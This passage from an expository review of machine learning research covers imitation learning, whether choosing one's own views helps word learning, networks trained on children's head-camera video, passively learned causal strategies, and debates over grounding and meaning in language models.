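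Foster and colleagues tested the effect of episode length, using episodes of 50 to 500 steps. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, length made little difference to how far the learner fell short of the expert. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences led to worse results, which the researchers attribute to the task itself getting harder.

The guarantee holds only if the learner's network can represent the expert's policy and uses the same weights at every step, as most networks do. If the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth can return, and in the worst case even interaction can't prevent it.

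Foster and colleagues also constructed cases where interaction helps for reasons unrelated to length. In one, a certain state reveals which policy is right, but the expert never goes there because it already knows the answer. Recordings of the expert therefore don't include that state. Even DAgger misses it because it doesn't explore on purpose, so only a learner that deliberately seeks information benefits.

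The result also fits discrete actions better than continuous ones. A learner can copy "turn left" exactly, but its copy of a joint angle will always be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where disturbances normally die away. If an error of 0.001 grew by 10% per step, it would reach about 0.3 after 60 steps and nearly 14 after 100.

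This applies to policies that respond smoothly and predictably to the current state, however they were trained on the expert's data. It is a worst case, and the walking task that Foster and colleagues used showed no such growth, even though it also had continuous actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies. Demonstrations that cover a wider range of states can prevent the problem, and committing to several actions at a time, called action chunking, also helped in simulations.

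Several papers from 2026 look for other reasons why interaction helps. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, trained language models to copy an expert's solutions to arithmetic and mathematics problems. When the expert was a further-trained version of the same model, the student matched it by copying a fixed set of its solutions, and feedback on the student's own attempts brought no improvement. When the solutions came from a source that the student couldn't imitate exactly, such as a much stronger model, the student fell well short. They also prove that this mismatch can give interaction an advantage even in a one-step task, where mistakes can't compound.

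In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion. Two routes around a table may be equally good, so a learner trying to reach the pencil doesn't need to copy the expert's habit of taking one of them. It only needs to know how good each action is, which can be much simpler to represent. The researchers prove that a learner can exploit this by consulting the expert about situations the learner itself encounters, but that demonstrations alone aren't enough in general. In their experiments, the advantage of consulting the expert was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

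Experts also make mistakes. If a person steering a robot makes a mistake in 5% of steps, only about one 60-step demonstration in 22 is free of mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, show that a learner restricted to recordings can need a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with their length to do as well as the expert would without mistakes. If the learner can ask the same unreliable expert what to do in situations its own actions lead to, the number grows much more slowly.

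They also point out that interaction often helps language models in practice, even when teacher and student have the same design. Zhang and colleagues found no such benefit in their tests. Noise in the teacher's answers could explain the difference, but neither paper directly compares the two sets of experiments.

When a robot fails to imitate demonstrations, *Physical AI* recommends looking for the cause in data coverage, training choices and distribution shift rather than in supervised learning itself. It also warns that a low loss on held-out demonstrations doesn't guarantee success, so engineers have to test the robot on the whole task.

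## Does choosing one's own views improve the learning of words?

An agent that walks up to a pencil sees it more closely and from several angles, while a captioner gets a single photograph. If the agent learns the word "pencil" better, the reason may be that it had more views, better views, or control over them. A film shot by someone else could also give a captioner more and better views, so the learner would need to act only to gain any benefit that comes from control.

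### A snapshot against a walk

In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained both kinds of learner on the same instructions, such as "find a red ball", in a small room with two objects. The objects came in ten colours and ten shapes, and training covered 96 of the 100 combinations. The test used the other four, red and green hats and red and green ice lollies, so the learners had practised with red things and with hats but never with a red hat.

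The agent earned a reward for walking into the correct object. The classifier received only the first frame of an episode and had to answer "left" or "right". Their networks were identical apart from the last layer.

| Learner | Practised combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, first frame only | 95% | 80% |
| Agent | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would score 50%, but 80% may be only slightly better than a learner could do by recognising colours alone. The wrong object could share the right one's colour or its shape. If each happened half the time, a learner that recognised only colours would score 75%.

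Hill and colleagues conclude that the agent generalised better because it saw richer views, which they call "effectively an implicit form of data augmentation". Data augmentation means training on altered copies of an image, such as mirrored or cropped ones, so that the network learns to ignore differences that don't matter. A moving agent gets similar variation without anyone making altered copies, since every step changes the size and position of the objects in its view.

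This explanation doesn't require the agent to choose anything. Another difference is that the agent learned from reward, while the classifier learned from correct answers. The agent could also walk up to the objects before deciding, in both training and testing, while the classifier had to decide from the far end of the room. Hill and colleagues suggest that this distance may be why the classifier made mistakes even on combinations it had practised. If distance also caused some of its mistakes on new combinations, then part of the agent's lead came from a better view of the objects during the test, rather than a better grasp of "red" or "hat".

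### The same agent in different worlds

The study's other experiments compare agents with agents. All of them chose their own movements, so choice can't explain the differences between them.

The agents could combine words in new ways. One learned to find 43 objects in a 3D room and to lift 31 of them. When told to lift the other 12, it did so almost perfectly. Another practised putting some objects on a bed or a tray, then did the same with objects it had only lifted before, with over 90% accuracy.

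To see how much the world matters, the researchers shrank the putting task to ten objects, three of which the agent practised putting on the bed. They ran it in the 3D room and in a flat grid of 9 by 9 squares:

| World | Practised objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed view from above | 99% | 40% |
| Grid, view centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
| 3D room, first-person view | 99% | 63% |

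Centring the view on the agent closed most of the gap. With a fixed view, a pencil one square to the agent's left can appear almost anywhere in the image. With a centred view, it always appears in the same place, so whatever the agent learns about that situation applies everywhere in the room. The centred view also hid part of the room, which might have forced the agent to develop a better memory. But the agent still scored 64% with a centred view large enough to show the whole room.

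The advantage of the 3D world was smaller for colours and shapes, where agents scored 97% on new combinations in 3D and 91% in the grid. With five agents in each condition, that difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers also tested negation, with instructions to find something that is "not a box". The agent learned to find every object by name but practised "not" with only some of the names. On the remaining names, it was right 40% of the time after practising "not" with 6 names, 60% after 40 names and 78% after 100 names. Guessing would give 50%, so the agent trained on 6 names tended to go to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other five objects in its practice set.

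A first-person view and a large vocabulary both helped, but neither requires the learner to choose its own views. A fixed dataset can include first-person video from a head-mounted camera, and its designer can add more words.

### The missing control

Separating the value of control from the value of the views would take a passive learner that receives exactly the frames the agent saw. Hill and colleagues did not include one. A full design would have four learners:

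| Learner | What it sees | What a lead over the previous row would show |
|---|---|---|
| Still-image classifier | the first frame | |
| Passive learner, arbitrary route | frames from a camera on a preset path | more views help |
| Passive learner, agent's route | the frames the agent saw | better views help |
| Agent | the frames it chose | control helps |

All four would have to take the same test, such as naming the objects in still images that none of them had chosen. A test that involved walking would be unfair to a passive learner, which might know the word "pencil" but fail to reach one. The tandem experiments showed that such a learner generally acts badly even after training on its partner's data.

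The agent's recordings also show which object is correct. A trained agent walks towards the right object, so a passive learner could pick whichever object grows larger in the recording, without using the instruction. Asking the learner to name the object that the agent approached would remove this shortcut.

The network that Jiang and colleagues trained on one child's head-camera video resembles the third learner in the table. It learned some words from views the child had helped to choose. But the study did not compare it with an active learner, or with a network trained on equally long video from a camera that nobody had steered purposefully.

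### Kittens in a carousel

In the 1963 experiment that inspired the tandem design, Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair could walk, and a mechanism passed its movements on to the other, which could not walk but saw much the same things. Afterwards the researchers placed the kittens on a visual cliff, a surface with an apparent drop on one side. The kittens that had walked treated the drop differently from the shallow side, while the passive ones showed no sign of telling them apart. Held and Hein concluded that animals need to move themselves to develop such visual skills.

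In 1970 Hein and colleagues tested whether being carried had made the passive kittens generally timid or inactive. They let kittens see with one eye while walking and with the other while being carried. The same kitten then passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed it with the other, which general timidity or inactivity could not explain.

Other researchers had trouble replicating the original result. In 1988 Walk and colleagues showed toy cars racing round a track to kittens that could not walk, and these kittens learned to recognise the drop. Kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not. Perhaps the passive kittens of 1963 had paid less attention. That might also explain the result with separate eyes, if a kitten watches less carefully while someone carries it.

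If attention was the cause, the finding may not apply to neural networks, since a training procedure can use every frame of a recording. Held and Hein measured whether kittens could guide their movements by sight, but did not test whether a passive kitten could recognise a familiar object. Recognition is closer to what a learner needs to name an object.

### How toddlers make their own close-ups

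Studies of children provide more direct evidence about words. In *Embodied attention and word learning by toddlers*, Yu and Smith (2012) put head cameras on six toddlers about 18 months old and on their parents. Each pair played with nine unfamiliar toys, three at a time. The parents used the toys' invented names during play but didn't know that the researchers would test the children afterwards.

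With three toys on a small table, an adult usually saw all of them at a similar size, while the toddlers often saw one that looked much larger than the rest. A single toy dominated almost 40% of the toddlers' frames and 5% of the parents'. A toy counted as dominant if it filled at least 5% of the image and more than half of the area taken up by toys. The dominant toy was in the child's hands 52% of the time and in the parent's hands 20% of the time.

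In the test, the child heard each name twice and had to look at the right toy out of three. The researchers counted a name as learned if the child chose correctly both times. The children learned an average of 5.5 of the nine names, while random looking would have produced about one. What mattered was the view at the moment the parent said the name:

| | Names learned | Names not learned |
|---|---|---|
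| Share of the child's image filled by the named toy | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Times the parent said the name | 4.5 | 6.5 |

The children heard the learned names less often than the others, so repetition can't explain the difference. *A bottom-up view of toddler word learning* (Pereira, Smith and Yu, 2013) also found that children learned an object's name when they heard it while seeing the object clearly, with little competition from other objects.

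A head camera shows roughly where a child is looking, although it doesn't track the eyes. *Visual Sensitivities in Toddlers' Hands Provide a Foundation for Shape Perception* reports that when young children handle objects, about 80% of their gaze falls within 20 degrees of the centre of the image. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* describes eye-tracking research in which infants who heard a name during play focused on one object instead of looking around at many.

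When a toddler holds a toy up to its face and the parent names it, the toy fills much of the toddler's view, so there is hardly anything else for the word to refer to. This removes much of the ambiguity that a captioner faces with a cluttered photograph about which object a word refers to.

Yu and Smith point out that their data are correlational. A child who finds a toy interesting will probably hold it close, and may also remember its name better because of that interest. The parents also took part in the choice, because in successful cases the toy was already large in the child's view about three seconds before they named it. Researchers could test whether control matters by having the parent hold the toy close to the child's face instead. If the child learned the name equally well, the close view would be enough.

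Toddlers also turn objects in particular ways. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* reports that they favour views in which an object's longest axis lies across the line of sight and, to a lesser extent, views in which it points straight at them. A toddler with a pencil would thus tend to look at it from the side or end-on, and to rotate it between these views. The preference gets stronger when the object is inside a transparent sphere, which feels the same from every side. This suggests that the preference doesn't simply come from how the object is easiest to hold. The paper argues that such views form a training set well suited to learning three-dimensional shape. The views can be copied, so a network could learn from them without handling objects itself.

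### Moving in order to describe

Several groups have built captioners that can move. Bigazzi, Landi and colleagues (2020), in *Explore and Explain*, made an agent that explores unfamiliar buildings and decides when to describe what it sees. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explore and Tell*, measured how much movement improves the description. Their agent starts at a bad viewpoint in one of 10,000 simulated scenes, moves around a piece of furniture with several objects on it, and writes a paragraph about everything there.

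The captioner first received ideal paths, which a program had calculated from the layout of the scene. Each path ended at a viewpoint that people had picked because it showed nearly all the objects clearly. With only this last view, the captioner scored 29.3 on CIDEr. With all the views along the path, it scored 42.1, so the extra views helped even when the last one was good. Averaging the views gave no benefit (28.4), so the captioner had to be able to weight them differently.

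An improved version of the captioner allows a comparison of different routes:

| Route | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules, such as moving towards the most objects | 33.9 |
| Learned navigator | 40.8 |
| Ideal path | 45.2 |

People's descriptions scored 96.7, so the choice of route accounts for a fairly small part of what the captioner lacked.

However, the agent didn't learn any words by moving. Hu and colleagues trained the navigator and the captioner separately, both on recordings of ideal paths. Walking around an unfamiliar object doesn't reveal what people call it, and the caption score, adjusted for path length, fell from 37.6 to 26.6 when a scene contained a kind of object absent from training. The navigator did almost as well as usual in those scenes.

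Koo, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Ambulatory Vision*, studied questions whose answer lies just outside the current view. For example, a model might see only part of a table when the question is how many mugs are on it. The model makes one move, consisting of a turn, a step of any length and another turn. A separate, frozen vision-language model then answers the question from the new view. The researchers first trained the moving model on correct moves and then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 whenever the other model answered correctly.

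| View used for the answer | Simulated homes | Scans of real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting view | 42.4 | 58.7 |
| Chosen by the same model before training | 50.2 | 55.0 |
| Chosen by GPT-5 | 72.1 | 64.9 |
| Chosen by the trained model | 83.7 | 70.7 |
| Ideal view | 84.9 | 78.1 |

The first column of scores gives the percentage of correct answers, and the second gives a score out of 100 from a language model that compared the answers with the correct ones. The trained model achieved nearly all of the possible gain from a better view in the simulated homes, and about 60% of it in the real ones. The gains would be smaller for ordinary photographs, because the researchers chose starting views that hid the relevant object.

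The same model answered the questions throughout, and its weights never changed, so it learned nothing about the word "mug" from the move. Choosing a view gave it better evidence, as walking up to a hat did for the DeepMind agent.

A model can even learn to choose views without acting. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *I-Perceive*, trained a model to turn an instruction into a camera position, using supervised learning on a fixed dataset. The dataset contained 162,000 examples from scans of real rooms and 70,000 from simulated ones, with more added for a second round of training. In each example, the target view already existed, and a vision-language model wrote an instruction to match it.

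### Exploring to retrain the captioner

The agent in *Embodied Image Captioning* (Galliena, Apicella and colleagues, 2025) does learn from the views it collects. Captioners commonly describe the same object inconsistently, for example as a couch from one side and a bed from another. To address this, the agent explores a scanned home for 300 steps, captions the objects it sees and records their positions on a 3D map to tell which captions belong to the same object. A language model then uses all of an object's captions, and how often each occurred, to produce a single training caption for every view of that object.

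An additional loss pulls the image features for different views of an object together:

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x^a, x^p) - d(x^a, x^n) + \varepsilon\big)$$

Here $x^a$ and $x^p$ are the features of two views of the same object, $x^n$ are those of a different object, $d$ is the distance between them, and the margin $\varepsilon$ is 2. If two views of a couch are 3 apart and a bed is 4 away, the loss is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and training moves the two couch views closer together and the bed further away.

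The researchers compared three ways of exploring: walking to random places, heading for the edge of the explored area, and following a learned policy. The policy's reward was the amount of disagreement among the captions for each object, so it looked for objects that the captioner described inconsistently. The route varies in this comparison while the captioner and its training method stay the same, as would be the case with the two passive learners in the missing control.

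The learned policy produced the best training captions in three of four combinations of captioner and set of homes, scoring 3 to 4 points out of 100 above the next best route in similarity to human captions. In the fourth, it came last, 4 points behind the best route.

The effect on the retrained captioners was less clear. In one set of homes, the BLIP2 captioner's SPICE score rose from 23.0 to 32.2 after random exploration, 29.8 after exploring the edges and 30.8 with the learned policy. The learned policy scored highest on similarity to human captions, at 71.0, compared with 69.5 for random exploration and 69.0 for exploring the edges. Random exploration was therefore enough for most of the improvement, which came from seeing objects from many sides and reconciling the captions.

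BLIP2 also had no influence on these routes. To save computation, the agent explored with a smaller captioner, CoCa, so the learned policy steered it toward objects that CoCa had trouble captioning. BLIP2 trained passively on views that CoCa had helped to select, and it still improved a great deal.

The agent's captioner generates its own training captions, so they contain only words it already uses. The captions can also be wrong, and Galliena and colleagues note that their method fails when most of the captions for an object repeat the same mistake. For example, if the captioner calls a pencil a pen from seven angles out of ten, it will probably learn to call it a pen from all ten.

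## How much can a learner that never acts understand?

Most of the captioning agents that move learned their words from recorded captions, and moving only gave them better evidence about a scene. So a learner may be able to learn what words mean without acting at all. Several groups have tested this with networks that learn only from recordings, including video from head cameras worn by young children.

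### Words from one child's head camera

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video, about 1% of the time the child was awake between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network's image encoder first trained on the child's video without any words. The network then learned to match video frames with what people said at the time. BabyCL, a later model, also learned to match frames with speech from the same child's recordings, but it had to process them in order, while the 2024 network could go through them many times.

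In a test like BabyCL's, the network picked the right one of four images 61.6% of the time across 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing and 66.7% for CLIP. When the researchers paired the utterances with random frames during training, accuracy dropped to 26.7%, so the network must have learned from the match between what the child saw and what people said.

However, ordinary speech is a less efficient way to learn names than labelled frames. A simple classifier trained on labelled frames reached 65.9% accuracy with only 1% of the labels. From this comparison, Vong and colleagues estimate that one labelled frame is worth at least seven natural utterances.

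Much of what the network learned was also tied to the child's surroundings. On photographs of 64 kinds of object against a white background, it scored 34.7%, while CLIP scored 99.4%. It associated the word "hand" with sand, because the adults mostly mentioned hands when the child was playing in sand. An experimenter who designs rooms for an agent can show the two separately, and a child can hold up a clean hand, but a network that learns from recordings depends on whether they happen to include the right frame.

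In Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*, Linda Smith, who co-wrote the study of toddlers' close-ups, called the work an elegant demonstration but not sufficient evidence of how children learn. The computational linguist Eva Portelance pointed out that it covers only nouns for physical objects, while children also learn verbs, structure and abstract concepts. Vong and colleagues expect verbs to be harder for their network because it learns from separate still frames.

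### From one child to 48

Because one child's recordings could have been unusually helpful, Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used about 500 hours of video from three children. They transcribed the videos automatically and trained separate networks for each child. On 41 kinds of object and place, the best networks for each child scored 51%, 49% and 43%. After watching a number of the videos, the researchers suspected that the lowest score arose because that child's parents often talked to each other about things the camera didn't show.

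Training the network on about 3.5 times as much data from the first child helped only a little, raising its score on the original test to 63.2%. More powerful language encoders made no consistent difference.

In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) used 2,441 hours of recordings from 48 children. To separate learning to see from learning words, they froze the image encoder and trained only the word embeddings and a small layer connecting them to the encoder. Some encoders had learned from about 1.7 billion internet images and others from 9.7 million frames of the children's own video, all without text.

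In tests on 60 common objects, the network with the largest internet-trained encoder picked the right photograph out of four in 81.6% of trials. With encoders trained on the children's video, accuracy was far lower at every amount of data. The internet-trained encoders also did better when the test images came from the children's cameras, so the style of the test photographs doesn't explain the gap. All the encoders could sort the test photographs almost perfectly when no words were involved. The difference appeared when the network had to link words to cluttered scenes from a child's day.

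Frank and colleagues conclude that a learner can acquire object names from children's everyday experience, but only if it already sees well. In their experiment, the better vision came from a fixed dataset of internet images, much like the ones captioners use, rather than from moving around.

### A few utterances carry most of the signal

Most of what people say around a child doesn't name anything in view. Frank and colleagues used a Gemini model to rate each pair of frame and utterance, and it classified 10% of the utterances as referring to something visible. Human ratings of a sample suggest the true share is about 16%. At the average rate of 697 utterances per hour, even 10% gives the learner about one useful utterance a minute.

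Training on this 10% alone raised accuracy from 81.6% to 88.8%, so for this kind of learner the other 90% of the speech was either useless or harmful for naming objects. Removing the 10% from the full collection greatly reduced accuracy, while removing an equally large set of other utterances, similar in length and in how often they contained common nouns, slightly improved it.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) got a similar figure with a different method in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*. They used CLIP to compare speech with video from 19 children and found a close match for 12.6% of adult utterances. The share was around 16% in some families and 8% in others. CLIP's scores are imperfect, though, and it gave a fairly high one to "Should I get you a fork?" in a kitchen scene with no fork.

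COCO's annotators wrote every caption about the picture in front of them, so a captioner doesn't have to work out whether the words refer to what it sees, a problem that takes up much of a child's effort. We therefore can't infer much from its success with nouns about how well it would handle ordinary conversation.

Children also learn at a different pace from the networks. Frank and colleagues estimate that a child is awake for about 4,000 hours a year, so a one-year-old has already had more experience than the researchers' largest training set contains. One-year-olds know few of the test words, but in their second year children learn far faster than the networks do when given more data. The researchers suggest that better memory, attention and social understanding could explain this. They didn't test whether learning to walk and handle objects contributes.

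### Recordings that a child helped to make

Unlike the networks, the children influenced these recordings. For instance, a child may have held a toy close while a parent named it, which was associated with better learning in Yu and Smith's study. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the child's actions, attention and social engagement contributed to their network's success.

So these experiments show that the learner doesn't have to be the one who acts, but not that words can be learned from just any stream of images.

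Children may also store something about action that these tests don't measure. *Consensus Paper*, a joint statement by researchers who favour an embodied view of language learning, cites studies in which the mechanisms for moving, sensing and feeling play a role when children process words. But it concedes that these studies mostly used single words in artificial tasks, and that researchers haven't found the effects, or haven't looked for them, in younger children.

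### Learning to experiment by watching

Object names are the easiest thing for a passive learner to learn, and cause and effect is harder. Suppose a film shows that a red light is on whenever a lamp is on. The lamp may power the light, the light may trigger the lamp, or a hidden switch may control both. Somebody in the room can turn the lamp off and see whether the light goes off too. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that a system that only fits recorded data can't learn more than such associations, whatever its training objective.

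Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out a way around this. A passive learner can't find out what caused what in a situation it hasn't met. But it might learn from recordings how to find out, and then run the experiment itself when the time comes. The recordings would show an expert doing two things in order:

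$$\underbrace{do(X_1 = x_1),\ \dots,\ do(X_n = x_n)}_{\text{try out each variable}}\ \ \underbrace{do(X_i = x^*)}_{\text{use what was learned}}$$

Here $do(X_1 = x_1)$ means setting the variable $X_1$ to the value $x_1$ by force, as opposed to merely observing it there.

The researchers tested this with systems of five variables, A to E, whose connections changed in every episode. The expert set each variable in turn and observed the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best variable to set. The learner trained only by copying the expert's actions.

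In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the hardest test, D was the best variable to set for changing E. For example, setting A to 1 might lower E by 0.5, while setting D to 1 raises it by 2. A learner that had memorised which variables usually matter would ignore D. The trained learner tried all five variables and then usually made the right choice, earning close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value.

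In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The learner then experimented on exactly those five, even for combinations that had never appeared in training.

The learner here had an easier task than the passive learner in the tandem experiments, which played badly after training on its partner's data, so the two results may not conflict. The tandem learner had to estimate the value of actions its partner rarely took, while this one only had to copy an expert that had systematically tried things out.

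### What the recordings have to contain

The result depends on several conditions. The learner must be able to act at test time, because watching alone was not enough at that stage. The recordings must include experiments and their results. In these tests, the recordings came from an expert that acted almost perfectly, and their supply was unlimited, so the learner never trained on the same episode twice.

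Explanations helped in a more complicated task with images. The objects differed in colour, shape and texture, but only one of these features counted in each episode, and the learner earned a reward for picking the object that was the odd one out in that feature. It could first use a magic wand to change one object, for example to make it the only square one, and then pick it up to test whether shape was the feature that counted. During training, the learner also had to predict sentences that explained the results, and it learned less readily without this extra task.

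Explanations could even resolve ambiguities in the examples. In one experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so learners couldn't tell from the images which feature mattered. Learners trained to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture.

Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of the wand task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two properties, such as colour or shape. The model could solve episodes in which the answer was the third property, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

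The researchers compare this to reading a scientific paper, where the data come from experiments even if the reader didn't run them. On this view, a captioner is limited less by having a fixed dataset than by what that dataset contains. For example, COCO's rule against describing what happened before or after the photograph excludes almost every record of an action and its result.

Lampinen and colleagues cite evidence that people, animals and artificial agents can learn much more efficiently when they act than when they learn passively, and they expect models with some active training to develop more robust strategies. Their own tasks had few variables, no feedback loops and a small set of possible experiments, so it is unclear whether the approach would work in a more complex setting such as a kitchen.

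### Putting actions and images in order

Vision-language models have trained on far more varied recordings, and *ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests what they have learned about acting. Its 8,972 questions are based on a simulated robot doing 29 household activities. In one task, the model gets the robot's first view, an ordered list of changes (say, the right hand grasps a pencil, then a drawer opens) and the later views, shuffled. It has to put the views in order. In the other task, the views are in order and the model has to put the shuffled changes in order.

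The table gives the percentage of steps that fit their place in the sequence. Length is the number of views, including the first.

| Task | Length | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the views | 3 | 84.6% | 86.1% | 93.6% |
| | 6 | 64.2% | 60.8% | 93.9% |
| | 10 | 46.9% | 37.0% | 95.1% |
| Order the changes | 3 | 86.3% | 87.9% | 92.1% |
| | 6 | 68.8% | 70.0% | 94.3% |
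| | 10 | 55.3% | 56.6% | 96.3% |

Longer sequences are harder partly because they have more possible orders, from two for a pair of shuffled views to 362,880 for nine. But people did just as well on the long sequences, so the growing gap between people and models must reflect something the models lacked.

In most of its errors, GPT-5 either reported a change that hadn't happened or missed one that had. It seldom confused one object with another. This suggests that it had trouble keeping track of the scene rather than knowing what the objects were.

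Other errors reflect who took the training pictures. GPT-5 mini mistook the robot's left hand for its right about twice as often as the reverse (9.4% against 4.7%). It did significantly worse with wide-angle and fisheye lenses, and raising the camera by half a metre lowered its score for ordering views by 13 points. Changing the images' realism made no significant difference.

ENACT doesn't compare models that have acted with models that haven't, so we can't conclude from it that the models fail because they have never acted. The closest case is Cosmos-Reason1, a small model trained on data about robots and physical interaction. It generally did better than models of similar size on sequences longer than five, but still far worse than people. That data was also recorded, so if it caused the improvement, better recordings can close some of the gap with people.

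GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also no longer leading models, and the gap may well have narrowed. Newer results come from different tests. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (February 2026) reported that 15 models still had significant weaknesses in basic skills when they had to control an agent through low-level movements, and that these weaknesses hurt them on complex tasks. *SocialCoAct* (October 2026) tests whether models can work out from a first-person view how a humanoid robot should act together with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had the second-best score, answering 76.1% of all questions correctly but only 40.7% of the hardest ones.

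### Do pictures add knowledge about the body?

If acting supplies knowledge that text lacks, pictures might supply some of it too. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, tested this with 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses and the body. One asks whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. The questions contain no images, so the researchers could compare vision-language models with the text-only models that engineers had built them from:

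| Language model | Text only | After training with images |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7 billion weights | 38.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 43.0% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | 62.3% | 63.9% |

The average gain was 2.3 points. The best model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69.0%, compared with 86.0% for people. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

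Oddly, the models did best on questions about senses they don't have. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 91.6% of the questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, compared with 88.0% for people, but only 60.0% of the visual ones. Text evidently contains a lot about which foods are bitter and which fruits have rough skin. Many of the visual questions also test spatial reasoning, because they require imagining a change, such as cutting a "3" in half horizontally and working out which way the lower half opens.

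A second test asked whether a word's embedding lies closer to its synonym than to its antonym, as "small" should lie closer to "little" than to "big". The text-only model BERT did best overall, with 72.2%. For visual words, however, CLIP did best, with 75.4%, so learning from images seems to have helped with those words.

Yang and colleagues suspect that captioned still images capture mostly surface features, and they suggest training on video, touch and interaction. But when they gave GPT-4o mini extra training on text-only questions from their own test, its score rose from 58.2% to 79.3%. Some of the missing knowledge, or at least the skill of applying it, can therefore come from words alone.

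### Grounding inside the network

Test scores can't show whether a network connects a word to the thing in front of it or merely guesses well. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked for the connection inside small networks they trained from scratch. They used transcripts of conversations with children that include notes about the scene, such as "takes book from mother". They gave every word two unrelated codes, one for the notes and one for speech. The codes for "book" in the scene and "book" in speech were therefore as different as those for "book" and "horse", and the network had to learn the link.

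The researchers then measured how much a matching scene helped the network predict the spoken word:

$$G = \text{average of } \log \frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{matching scene})}{P(\text{word} \mid \text{other scene})}$$

If "pencil" has a probability of 0.2 after a scene with a pencil and 0.02 after a scene with a mug, then $G$ is log 10, or about 2.3.

In transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, $G$ rose steadily during training. At first it was highest for words that often appeared with their scene codes, but this relationship weakened while $G$ kept rising, so counting co-occurrences can't fully explain the result. An LSTM showed hardly any effect. LSTMs can use visual input, since the decoder in *Show and Tell* was an LSTM and clearly used the image, but a network that has to compress the whole scene into its memory is at a disadvantage.

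Wu and colleagues traced the effect to a few attention heads in the middle layers, which carry information from the scene code to the point where the network predicts the word. Switching these heads off raised the average loss on the word from 4.77 to 5.62, which roughly halves its typical probability. Switching off the same number of other heads barely changed the loss, which was 4.76.

They repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO and dialogues about them, using an image encoder that had never trained on text. Again, some heads carried information from the part of the image that showed the object. Switching those heads off raised the loss from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off other heads raised it only to 8.11. This is evidence that the network grounded words in image regions, although it learned only to predict the next word and never acted. They also found similar heads in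 LLaVA but haven't systematically tested what those heads do.

Wu and colleagues see this as closer to Harnad's idea than a correlation between words and images would be, because interfering with the connection changes what the network predicts. They acknowledge that their text experiment links symbols to other symbols. The image experiment goes further, but Coelho Mollo and Millière's objection to purely internal links still applies.

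### Does meaning need action?

That objection belongs to an older dispute, whose best-known argument is about an octopus. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between a linguistic expression and what a speaker wants to convey with it, which is usually about something outside language. They imagine two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts replying in place of one of them. It can handle small talk, but when the other person meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't work out an answer because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

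Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language, such as text alone, can't learn meaning. They allow that a system could learn meaning if its data also include something beyond form that reflects what speakers intend. Their argument therefore isn't aimed at captioners, which learn from pictures as well as words, and it doesn't require the learner to act.

Lampinen and colleagues describe the octopus test as an argument about causal structure in the world that is only latent in language. Their own results suggest, in reply, that text also records what people did, what happened and why, and that a model can sometimes apply such a pattern to a new case. Current language models can suggest ways to fend off a bear, but they have trained on many pages about bears and weapons, while the octopus had only two people's messages. Their success shows that a learner can get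 much further with text than the story implies, but it doesn't settle whether the models mean anything by what they write.

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) make a stronger claim in *Experience Grounds Language*. They describe five widening "world scopes" that a learner can draw on: small text collections, the internet, perception, action and social life. Each adds information that the earlier ones lack. For example, a learner might be asked whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. It may read that oranges and baseballs both roll, and it can see their shapes in pictures. Someone who has handled all three also knows that an orange feels similar to a baseball in the hand but has a peel and gives way when squeezed, like a banana.

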